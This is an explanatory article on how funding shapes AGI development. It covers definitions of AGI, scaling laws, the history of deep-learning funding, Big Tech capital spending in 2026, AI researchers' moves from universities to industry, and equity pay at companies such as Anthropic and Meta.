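# How money shapes the pursuit of artificial general intelligence: researchers' careers, investors and corporate strategy

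## What is AGI, and why does pursuing it take so much money?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and researchers disagree about how near it is. Several companies say they aim to build it, or something close to it. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, mainly through its laboratory DeepMind; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and SpaceX, whose AI business began as the separate company xAI. Each trains its own models, which are large programs that learn from data to produce text, software or images. Training and running a model takes compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them.

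Until about 2012, grants funded most research on the methods behind these models. Funders now include venture capital funds, the largest technology companies, bond buyers and stock market investors, who do not all expect the same thing in return. Funding changed partly because AGI would be valuable to whoever built it, and partly because researchers found that models improve with more compute.

### Definitions of AGI

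OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”. Because this definition is based on paid work, investors can easily see a market for AGI. Employers already pay wages for this work, and a company with a cheaper substitute for most of it would have customers in every industry. However, the company might not keep much of the proceeds. If several rivals built AGI at about the same time, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running the chips.

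Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term “powerful AI”. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in Leonhard's *Defining artificial general intelligence* (2024), defines it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and engineering, and able to prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. His shorthand is a “country of geniuses in a datacenter”, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains as machines with Nobel-level ability across many sectors. “Country” refers to the number of copies. In the 2024 essay, Amodei expects the chips that trained such a model to then run millions of copies of it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A company would therefore be buying compute both to develop the model and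 to run it as a workforce.

A system that proves theorems and writes good novels could satisfy Amodei's definition and still fall well short of OpenAI's, because much economically valuable work consists of driving, nursing, cooking and repairing things. Checking a forecast therefore requires knowing which definition it uses. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Amodei had suggested powerful AI might arrive within one to two years. He was forecasting a system that meets his own definition, so its arrival would not settle whether OpenAI had reached AGI under its charter.

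OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which no longer refers to economic value. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less weight on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). None of these wordings includes a way to measure AGI, so investors drawn by the promise of AGI have no agreed point at which to judge whether that promise has been kept.

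### Scaling laws as an argument for spending

OpenAI said in its charter that it expected to need “substantial resources”. Less than two years later, its researchers published a formula that helped quantify that need.

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that a computer tunes until the network predicts the next piece of a text well. Researchers measure its errors with a quantity called the loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of very different sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then plotted the loss against the size of the network, the amount of data and the compute. The points lay on smooth curves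 over more than six orders of magnitude. For compute, with enough data and a network of the best size for the budget, the curve is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop-days. (A petaflop-day is the work of a machine that does a million billion operations a second, running for a day.)

The formula gives a loss of about 2.37 for a budget of 10 petaflop-days and about 2.11 for 100 petaflop-days. Ten times the compute therefore lowers this measure of error by about 11%, since 10 to the power of −0.05 is about 0.89. A loss of 2.37 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing the next token from about eleven equally likely candidates, and a loss of 2.11 to choosing from about eight. Another factor of ten lowers the loss by a further 11%, to 1.88. Halving the loss requires roughly a million times the compute (2 to the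 power of 20), if the curve holds that far.

Those returns are meagre, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise interprets the paper's exponents for model size and data as diminishing returns of a few percent per doubling. The finding was useful for raising money because the results were regular. Kaplan and colleagues could vary the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 and change the loss only slightly, so long as the total number of parameters stayed the same. They could also predict roughly where a long training run would end from its early stretch. A laboratory that trusts these curves can use small runs to forecast a large one, and can tell an investor in advance what the next investment should achieve, at least in terms of loss. Rearranging a network's layers will not make up the difference if the laboratory cannot afford the next tenfold increase in scale.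 Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, was one of the paper's ten authors and was credited with guidance throughout.

The weak point in the argument is the step from loss to revenue. Customers pay for useful work, such as a properly drafted contract or a fault found in their software, and Kaplan and colleagues did not measure how that kind of usefulness changes with scale. An optimist can plausibly argue that most words in a text are easy to guess, so the last few percent of improvement in average loss may come from passages where guessing well takes something like understanding, but this does not follow from the formula. Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that the trend must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. The formula covers only training and leaves out the chips a company needs afterwards to serve its users.

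The argument above dates from 2020, and more recent theory is more cautious. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the scaling law a minimum error that no amount of compute removes, and treats the law as a local fit whose slope can differ between experimental settings. It also puts the best use of compute near the point where neither model size nor data supply limits the other, whereas Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger models.

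### Who paid for deep learning, 1987 to 2019

For decades, few researchers worked on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his part in it, moved from the United States to the University of Toronto in the 1980s. In 1987 he joined the first research programme of CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Sandusky (2024) recounts in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* that CIFAR and Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council paid for his work when scepticism about neural networks was widespread and funding repeatedly ran short. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on neural computation. Hinton led it for ten years, and Yann LeCun joined early on. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

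This kind of money is a grant, which the researcher does not pay back. The funder gets no ownership and expects research, usually published, in return. CIFAR's own funds come from the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec and from foundations, individuals and companies, so public and charitable funders took the risk while the field looked unpromising. Sandusky was writing for CIFAR in the week of the prize, and a funder's account of its own foresight calls for some caution, since grants also went to ideas that nobody now remembers. But The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport it isn’t* gives much the same account from outside CIFAR, saying that an international collaboration under Hinton had the time, intellectual space and money to make the breakthroughs.

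In 2012 Hinton and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a system that recognised objects in pictures far better than earlier ones. They formed a company, DNNresearch, and that December Hinton held a silent auction for it during the field's main conference. According to a 3M company blog, Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then an independent start-up, all bid, and Google won at $44 million. The University of Toronto's announcement of the sale, *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013), gives no price but mentions that Google had recently donated $600,000 to Hinton's research group. The donation, like a grant, bought no ownership, although a company that gives to a laboratory also gets to know the people in it. A few months later Google paid about seventy times as much for the company, the full-time work of Krizhevsky and Sutskever, and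 Hinton's work for part of the year.

Other companies recruited from the same small group of researchers. Facebook hired LeCun from New York University to run its new AI group, which MIT Technology Review described as part of deep learning's shift from a mainly scientific pursuit to an industrially important one. Andrew Ng, another early member of the CIFAR programme, went to Baidu to head its research. *Million-Dollar Babies*, an extract from The Economist in Machine Learning Times, cites the data firm Quid's figure of about $8.5 billion for technology giants' spending on AI deals in 2015, four times the 2010 total. Companies including Microsoft and Google had already used machine learning, as The Conversation points out, but after 2012 companies wanted to own the research as well as apply it. Public money no longer set the pace of research, though it continued, and Canada later set up three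 national AI institutes.

DeepMind, which had bid unsuccessfully for Hinton's company in 2012, was backed by venture capital. One of its founders, Demis Hassabis, was a 34-year-old neuroscientist when he went to a cocktail party at the investor Peter Thiel's San Francisco house, according to a New York Times history reprinted in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023). Thiel became an early investor. Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, most of which will return little or nothing, and depend on selling a few of them later for many times what they paid. DeepMind's founders wanted to build a general-purpose AI, which could have taken decades, but their investors could profit sooner if another company bought DeepMind. Google did so in January 2014. It wanted talent, and in effect it paid the venture investors for progress towards AGI long before anyone could say whether AGI was possible.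 *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014) put the price at a reported $400 to $500 million, while *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) put it at more than $500 million. Either price was at least nine times what Google had reportedly paid for Hinton's company about a year before. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology, according to two people whom Efrati cites as familiar with the deal.

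OpenAI began as an attempt to do without such funders. Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Sutskever, who had sold his start-up to Google, were among those who founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Donors to a nonprofit receive no shares or repayment and can expect only that the organisation will pursue its mission. This becomes a difficulty when costs rise by multiples, because donors get nothing back to put into the next round. OpenAI's charter set out its need for substantial resources alongside a promise to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, so the people who wrote it could see the tension.

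In 2019 OpenAI turned to outside investors, through a company that the nonprofit controlled and that capped what shareholders could earn. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the cap as part of an attempt to align the organisation's incentives with a good outcome. Some of the founders left after disagreements over the change. OpenAI made the change based on its own expectations, before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020. The scaling laws gave it a reason to go further, although people often say they forced the original decision.

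From then on, OpenAI could also take money from strategic investors, typically cloud or chip companies that sell to the laboratory they fund or compete with it. Like a venture fund, a strategic investor hopes its shares will gain value, but it also hopes to sell its own products and get early access to the laboratory's technology. It may profit from the sales even if the shares gain less than it hoped.

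### Capital spending in 2026

Capital spending is money spent on things meant to last, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The clearest public measure of its present scale is how much Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend this way. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the companies' forecasts at the end of October and got $720 to $740 billion for 2026. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, also gives a figure of more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level two years earlier. The forecasts below are from Fitzgerald. The last column shows free cash flow, which is what a company has left from its operations after capital spending, and uses Financial Times figures from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

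| Company | 2026 capital spending, forecast in January | Forecast in October | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |

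Google's share alone was $51.4 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, it spends $44 million, the amount it reportedly paid for Hinton's company, in a little under two hours.

Not all of this money is for AGI, and nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much is. Amazon's figure includes its retail business, and its cloud unit accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Fitzgerald counts for the quarter. Google and Meta also use AI chips to rank search results and choose advertisements, which already earn money. Fitzgerald also counts how often each company mentions superintelligence, and the latest count was zero for both Amazon and Google. But the four-company total leaves out some large spenders. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI and others, expects to spend $90 to $95 billion in its 2027 financial year, according to International Business Times' *Amazon,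 Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). SpaceX, which listed on the stock market in June, plans to spend $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion next year, according to Finance.ua. The rent that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for compute should not be added to the total, since much of it pays for data centres that the cloud companies have already counted.

For years the technology giants could pay for their data centres with profits from advertising, software and retail, but those profits no longer cover the spending. Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations brought in, according to calculations from company filings in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft spent no more than its operations brought in.

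Much of the new money is debt. The same five companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bondholders expect interest and repayment on fixed dates and get nothing extra if the borrower builds AGI, so they care about whether its ordinary business can cover those payments.

Public shareholders are in the opposite position. They have no promise of repayment, but they own part of the company and can sell their shares the same day. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's results missed analysts' expectations in October, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Its shares fell almost 13% in a day, wiping out $500 billion of market value, more than twice what Alphabet plans to spend on capital projects in the whole year.

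A falling share price does not quickly undo this spending. Google reports that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went into servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of around six years, and the rest into data centres that may last up to forty. At the end of September the company had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations still to begin. Investors are divided on how long the spending can continue. In a November Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large data-centre operator to announce a cut within six months. But the companies have told shareholders to expect more spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

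## Why do AI researchers leave universities for companies?

Companies offer AI researchers higher pay, as well as chips and data that few universities can afford. Both advantages grew after 2012, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to researchers' moves to companies since then. Two studies from 2026 track tens of thousands of researchers through their careers. They give good evidence on who left, how much more companies paid and how far publishing fell afterwards, but neither includes the researchers' own reasons for moving.

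### Pay in universities and companies

Press reports about AI researchers' pay mostly cover a few stars. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) measured pay across the field by matching people who wrote AI papers to confidential US Census Bureau records of what employers pay. Because the name and institution on a paper are often not enough to identify one person, the study searched for people of that name living within about 50 miles of the institution and kept the one whose payroll record showed a job there within two years of the paper. This matched 63% of paper-author pairs and produced a sample of 42,000 researchers between 2001 and 2021. Payroll records continue after someone stops publishing, whereas a study based only on papers loses track of many of the people who left.

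The study's definitions of AI researchers and industry are broad. An AI researcher is anyone whose most frequent subject is AI or a related field, such as data science or mathematical optimisation, and industry is any employer outside higher education, including hospitals. By these definitions, industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The table gives annual earnings in 2015 dollars.

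| Group and year | Industry | Universities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, 2001 | $595,000 | $301,000 | $294,000 |
| Top 1%, 2021 | $1,940,000 | $392,000 | $1,548,000 |
| Top 10%, 2001 | $236,300 | $183,500 | $52,800 |
| Top 10%, 2021 | $517,300 | $185,700 | $331,600 |

The top 1% figures are the pay at the threshold of that group, so most of its members earned more. At that threshold, industry paid twice as much as universities in 2001 and almost five times as much in 2021. The gap in dollars grew more than fivefold, while the gap among scientists in all fields grew by 75%.

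The wage records behind these figures include income from stock options that employees have exercised and from shares that have vested, meaning the employees now own them. They leave out unexercised options and any profit from selling shares, so the true gap at the top was probably wider.

The gap in average pay was much smaller than the gap at the top. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women averaged $113,000 in industry and $77,000 in universities. Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation over the two decades, though Akcigit and colleagues attribute this partly to a growing share of PhD students and adjunct teachers in the sample.

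As industry pay rose, the share of university AI researchers moving to industry each year also rose, from about 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% in 2021. In 2021, 6.6% of researchers under 40 left, about six times the 1.1% rate among older researchers. The records include postdocs and many PhD students as university employees, so many of those who left had probably never held a permanent academic post.

After 2017, the increase among younger researchers came from moves to large, established companies, which the study defines as those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Akcigit and colleagues connect this with the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which Google researchers published that year. Transformers improve with more data and compute, and large companies had plenty of both. This explanation is plausible, but part of the rise may have come from Google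 reaching the study's 20-year threshold in 2018. Pay, compute and departures also all increased over the same years, so the timing alone cannot show whether pay or compute caused the departures.

The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and well before the pay rises of 2025. They therefore contain nothing like the $250 million over four years that Meta reportedly offered one researcher (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*).

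### How companies choose whom to hire

Researchers who publish a lot about AI may move to companies because companies seek them out, or because they wanted a company job all along. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tries to separate these explanations. It links computer science papers to online professional profiles to trace the careers of about 150,000 people around the world. Among those who finished a PhD in 2005, 5% worked for Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM three years later, and 26% had a tenure-track post, the usual route to a permanent professorship. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 11% and 15%. The company figures don't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

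To test the effect of a publication, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading conference in the field that makes its rejected submissions and referees' scores public. They studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020. Editors accepted most papers with high scores and rejected most with low ones, but papers with middling scores could easily have been either accepted or rejected. In the main analysis, the researchers left out anyone already working for one of the six companies. They also gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones, until the two groups had the same average age, education, job history and typical referee score.

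Miserocchi and colleagues found that having a paper accepted raised a researcher's chance of working for one of the six companies by 2.9 percentage points a year after the conference, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was strongest among students and postdocs, reaching 9.4 points after three years, and was about 2 points for people with other university jobs. Accepted papers still had average scores 0.38 points higher than rejected ones on a ten-point scale, so slightly better papers could explain some of the difference. Even so, this is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of people who publish with people who do not.

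An editor's decision to accept or reject a paper changes what employers see on a researcher's CV, but has little effect on how much the researcher wants money or better chips. The result therefore suggests that companies' demand limited the number of moves, and that some researchers whose papers were rejected would have moved if offered a job.

Acceptance made male students and postdocs more likely to join one of the six companies, but had no lasting effect of this kind on women. Women instead became about 7 percentage points more likely to hold a tenure-track post one to two years after the conference. The study cannot show whether women received different offers or chose differently among similar ones.

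### Publishing after the move

Researchers who join companies publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 with people of the same age and field who moved from one academic job to another. Comparing only people who changed jobs removes some of the differences between those who move and those who stay. Three years later, those who had gone to industry published about 65% fewer papers a year than the academic movers, obtained 530% more patents and earned 63% more.

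The number of papers changed more than the number of patents, although the estimated percentage change was larger for patents. Researchers who left averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year before moving, so the estimates amount to roughly 1.4 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents per person each year.

The earnings figure also depends on starting pay. Before the move, those who left for industry earned about 37% less on average than the academic movers, probably because more of them were early in their careers. A relative gain of 63% brought them to about the same level. The average leaver therefore earned far less than people at the top of the market, and for many a company job may have been mainly a way out of low junior pay.

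The groups' output and pay had followed similar paths in the years before the move, which suggests that the move caused these changes. But researchers were not randomly assigned to companies, and someone who had lost interest in writing papers might have chosen industry for that reason. The analysis also covers only people who remained in their new sector for several years. About 30% of those who move to industry stay less than five years, and the effect on them could be smaller.

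Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall using different records and a different comparison. Five years after joining one of the six companies, researchers published 57% fewer papers a year relative to people who had taken tenure-track posts. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers. From this they estimate that the public loses 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year.

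They treat these totals with caution. Researchers who moved to companies had been publishing more and more before they left. The totals are too high if these researchers did so to attract an offer, because their output would have dropped anyway, and too low if their output would have kept speeding up at a university. The calculation also compares them with people who got tenure-track posts, and universities might not have had enough of these posts for everyone who left.

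Companies may patent unpublished results or use them in products, but outside researchers cannot check or build on results they have never seen. Miserocchi and colleagues note that the largest declines in publishing include those in computer security and robotics, where independent testing matters for the public. They also found that researchers who moved became relatively more likely to produce AI papers in the most cited tenth. By contrast, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, report that novelty and impact tend to fall after a move. The drop in the number of papers is therefore better established than any change in their quality.

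### Do AI researchers pay for the freedom to publish?

Researchers who move to companies earn more and publish less, so they seem to trade publishing for pay. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the best-known study of this kind of trade-off, compared the multiple job offers that individual biologists received and found that employers who let scientists publish tended to offer lower pay. Economists call this a compensating differential, since a worker accepts less money for a job that is better in other ways. Comparing offers to the same person matters because the most able scientists may get both high pay and freedom to publish, which would hide the trade-off in a comparison between different people.

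Some academics seem to choose university work over higher pay. In *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025), Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at New York University, said he had received many offers from industry but put his university work first. Larry Birnbaum of Northwestern University said that corporate researchers with PhDs can earn up to five times a professor's average salary of $155,000. Professors who turn down that much money must value something about university work, but it could be teaching, job security or the choice of subject as much as publishing.

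The gap probably grew so much because companies came to expect larger profits from AI research and bid against one another for the few people who could do it. Stern's argument does not easily explain the growth, because researchers would have had to start valuing publication several times more highly than they did in 2001, and nothing suggests that they did. For much of this period, researchers could also join a company and still publish important work, and some could have high pay, plenty of compute and well-known papers in the same job. Google researchers published the transformer openly, and OpenAI published early versions of GPT, the series of models that later powered ChatGPT.

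If Stern is right, then as companies restrict what their staff may publish, they will have to pay more to attract researchers who care about publishing. Pay did rise sharply in 2025, but competition between companies would also have raised it. Testing the idea would require data on the pay and publishing terms of several job offers to the same AI researcher, which neither of the 2026 studies has.

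### Compute, colleagues and belief in AGI

Access to compute is the most convincing motive besides pay. Given the scaling laws, a researcher who wants to study the largest models may have to join a company that can afford to train them. Akcigit and colleagues also emphasise large datasets and specialised hardware that few universities can afford. Among the AI areas that Miserocchi and colleagues examined, publishing fell least in natural language processing, the field that includes language models. They speculate that companies have an advantage there because of their data and compute.

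The evidence on colleagues is indirect. Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor the ICLR conference in return for a booth and a chance to meet researchers. Students and postdocs with an accepted paper became about 1 percentage point more likely to join one of the smaller sponsors within a year. There was no such increase for companies that sponsored the conference only in the year before or after. Meeting people therefore seems to affect where young researchers go, although this may be as much because they learn about a job as because they come to want to work with a particular team. Companies put effort into such meetings. When Google was recruiting a student whom Northwestern also wanted, it arranged for the student to talk to its co-founder Sergey Brin and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Sternlicht.

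Neither study measures belief in AGI. Akcigit and colleagues do not separate AGI companies from other employers, and the other study covers six companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic, where this motive might matter most. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so Sutskever and the other founders could not expect shares. This suggests that belief in AGI can matter, although a nonprofit can still pay high salaries. Doubts about AI can also keep researchers away from companies. Luís Amaral of Northwestern told Sternlicht that he worries about exaggerated claims for language models and about the social and environmental harm that AI companies may cause.

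Researchers' beliefs about AGI also affect how much an offer seems worth to them. If two people are offered the same shares in an AGI company, the one who expects AGI sooner will expect the shares to be worth more. So even if a researcher accepts equity in place of salary, that choice does not show whether the mission or the money mattered more.

### Brain drain or a growing field?

Sanders and Schneier argue that universities are already losing out. They cite a 2025 paper whose model, based on nearly seven million publications, estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This appears to be the study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who also found that young, highly cited people from leading institutions were the most likely to leave. The figure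 of 100 compares groups that differ in both age and citations, and it does not mean that a large share of young academics leave each year. But it does suggest that universities lose a disproportionate number of their most promising people.

Professors' departures also hurt students. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, whose research Miserocchi and colleagues cite, found that students founded fewer start-ups when technology companies hired away their universities' AI professors. Departing professors take knowledge and contacts that students could have used, and counts of missing papers do not include this loss. Students are leaving too. Henry Hoffman, chair of computer science at the University of Chicago, told Sternlicht that one dropped out of a PhD to accept a high six-figure offer from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Others leave to found their own laboratories.

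The professors Sternlicht interviewed disagreed about whether this amounts to a brain drain, and some saw universities as a thriving part of an expanding market. Headcounts partly support the more optimistic professors. In the sample of Akcigit and colleagues, the number of AI researchers in universities rose from about 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 in 2020–21, but the universities' share fell because industry grew faster, from 3,500 to 22,500. These numbers include students and temporary staff, and do not show whether the best people stayed.

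Universities are also competing for staff and students. Johns Hopkins plans to spend $2 billion over five years on a data science and AI institute with 750 PhD students and more than 100 new tenure-track professors. The university would struggle to justify an institute that large without strong demand for its graduates, much of it from companies.

The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada was 22% higher in 2024 than in 2022, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The report attributes all of the growth to people going into academia, after a decade in which new graduates had mainly gone into industry.

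The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers 2024–25 PhDs in all areas of computing, suggests that this change may have been brief. Among US graduates whose jobs were known, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then returned to 61.4% in 2025, close to the 60.4% of 2020. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. These trends come from 63 departments and schools that reported every year. In the full 2025 survey, the destinations of 28% of US graduates were unknown, so small changes deserve little weight. The share was higher in AI, where 70% of new PhDs took private sector jobs in 2023, according to Sternlicht.

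High demand from companies could still benefit universities if it drew more people into research. The Computing Research Association reports that foreign applications to computing PhD programmes rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025, and domestic applications by 44%, although one person can apply to several programmes. The departments covered by these figures awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 50% more than in 2020. But most of those graduates began their doctorates before the recent pay rises, and new enrolments fell by 15% in 2025 even as applications rose.

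Interest in the field is therefore not enough to increase the number of researchers, because someone has to teach and pay the students, and companies are hiring the people who could teach them. Hoffman says that growing demand for PhD places has put pressure on his department to recruit more professors. The supply from abroad is also uncertain. International applicants to computing PhD programmes outnumber domestic ones by more than four to one, but Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year.

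## How are researchers at AGI companies paid, and does the pay affect what they say?

Senior researchers at AGI companies usually receive a salary, sometimes a bonus, and equity (shares or rights to shares). The equity can be worth many times the salary, but researchers have to stay for years to own all of it and may have to wait longer to sell it. This gives them a financial reason to stay at the company and to want it to grow. It may also discourage them from criticising the company in public, although some have.

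### The parts of a pay package

TechRepublic reported that in 2025 Microsoft was offering top engineers salaries of more than $400,000 a year when it had to compete for them, plus nearly $2 million in shares on joining. Companies may also offer cash bonuses for joining, for good results or for staying until a certain date.

Equity grants mostly take two forms. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price. If the exercise price is $3 and the share is worth $83, the option is worth $80. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the employee a share without the employee having to buy it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports figures from Anthropic's S-1, the disclosure document for its November 2026 stock market listing. At the end of June, the company's outstanding options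 had an average exercise price of $2.89 and would have given their holders a total profit of $98.2 billion. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by September, but an average per employee would mean little because the S-1 does not show how the options are divided among individuals.

Employees gain ownership of a grant in instalments as it vests, commonly over four years and often after an initial period in which nothing vests. At Anthropic this initial period is six months, according to Jacob Coxon, a former researcher. Vested options accounted for $50.1 billion of the $98.2 billion. The rest was still subject to conditions, and employees who leave normally lose whatever has not vested.

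Even vested shares can be hard to sell while a company is private, because they have no public market. Some companies therefore organise tender offers, in which employees can sell some of their shares to the company or to investors. The Information reported such a sale at Anthropic in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. People who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person.

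A larger offer opened in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites reports that buyers were struggling to find sellers, and the completed sales came to about $4.66 billion. Shares that sold for $25.91 in the offer were worth $83 at the listing price seven months later. The sellers included Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*.

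After a company lists on the stock market, a lock-up agreement usually stops employees and early investors from selling their shares for a fixed period, because a rush of sales could push the price down. Anthropic let employees sell 10% of their shares on the first day and will let them sell another 35% after its first results as a listed company, early in 2027. After that, most will have to use trading plans that set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Companies usually impose such plans only on senior managers. US rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic will require 60 for many employees.

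The seven founders have a longer lock-up, of up to a year, although they can sell 29% of their holdings after about six months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each also planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the listing itself. Existing shareholders sold seven times that number in total, so each founder apparently received about $280 million at the final price.

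### How a $1 million grant grew

Suppose a researcher joined Anthropic in March 2025, when investors valued the company at $61.5 billion, and received $1 million of RSUs at the price those investors paid. Protos gives that price as $5.61 a share, adjusted for a later share split, so the grant would have been about 178,000 shares. The table shows the grant's pre-tax value over time, using prices from Protos and the listing price from Mint. The last column shows what the grant would have been worth if it had grown as fast as the company's valuation.

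| Date | Company valuation | Price per share | Value of the grant | Value without dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $5.61 | $1 million | $1 million |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $14.10 | $2.5 million | $3.0 million |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $25.91 | $4.6 million | $6.2 million |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $58.90 | $10.5 million | $15.7 million |
| November 2026 (listing) | about $1.5 trillion | $83 | $14.8 million | $24.4 million |

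The valuation rose about 24-fold, but the share price rose only about 15-fold because of dilution. Anthropic issued new shares to investors, employees and others, which took the total from about 11 billion to about 18 billion, counting rights to shares, so each existing share became a smaller part of the company.

If the grant vested evenly over four years, the researcher would have owned about $6.2 million of it at the listing, after 20 months. The other $8.6 million would have vested only if the researcher stayed. If the first-day limit of 10% applied only to vested shares, the researcher could have sold about $0.6 million.

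A 10% move in Anthropic's share price would change the value of the whole grant by about $1.5 million, more than three years of a $400,000 salary. The shares closed 17.1% above the listing price on their first day, then fell by as much as 10% before trading opened the next morning, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Financial advisers normally advise against having both a job and most of one's savings depend on one company, but vesting and lock-ups leave employees little choice.

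Anthropic is also an unusually successful case. Gulf News reports that eight of the ten largest US listings of 2026 were trading below their offer prices the day before Anthropic's debut. Grants at start-ups that fail can become worthless.

### Meta's offers and its rivals' responses

In June 2025, Meta began offering very large pay packages to recruit researchers from its competitors for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported offers of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, according to Axios. Meta's spokesman told WIRED that the size and structure of the packages had been misrepresented, and a senior Meta executive told staff that only a few people in leadership roles could expect such sums.

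OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered many of his staff signing bonuses of about $100 million. He was competing with Meta to keep those staff, and a signing bonus differs from a package of shares that vests over several years. Meta probably made some offers in the hundreds of millions, since Entrepreneur's *'We Don't Negotiate'* also cites a reported package of more than $200 million for a researcher formerly at Apple. But the reports do not show how many people received such offers or what conditions they had to meet.

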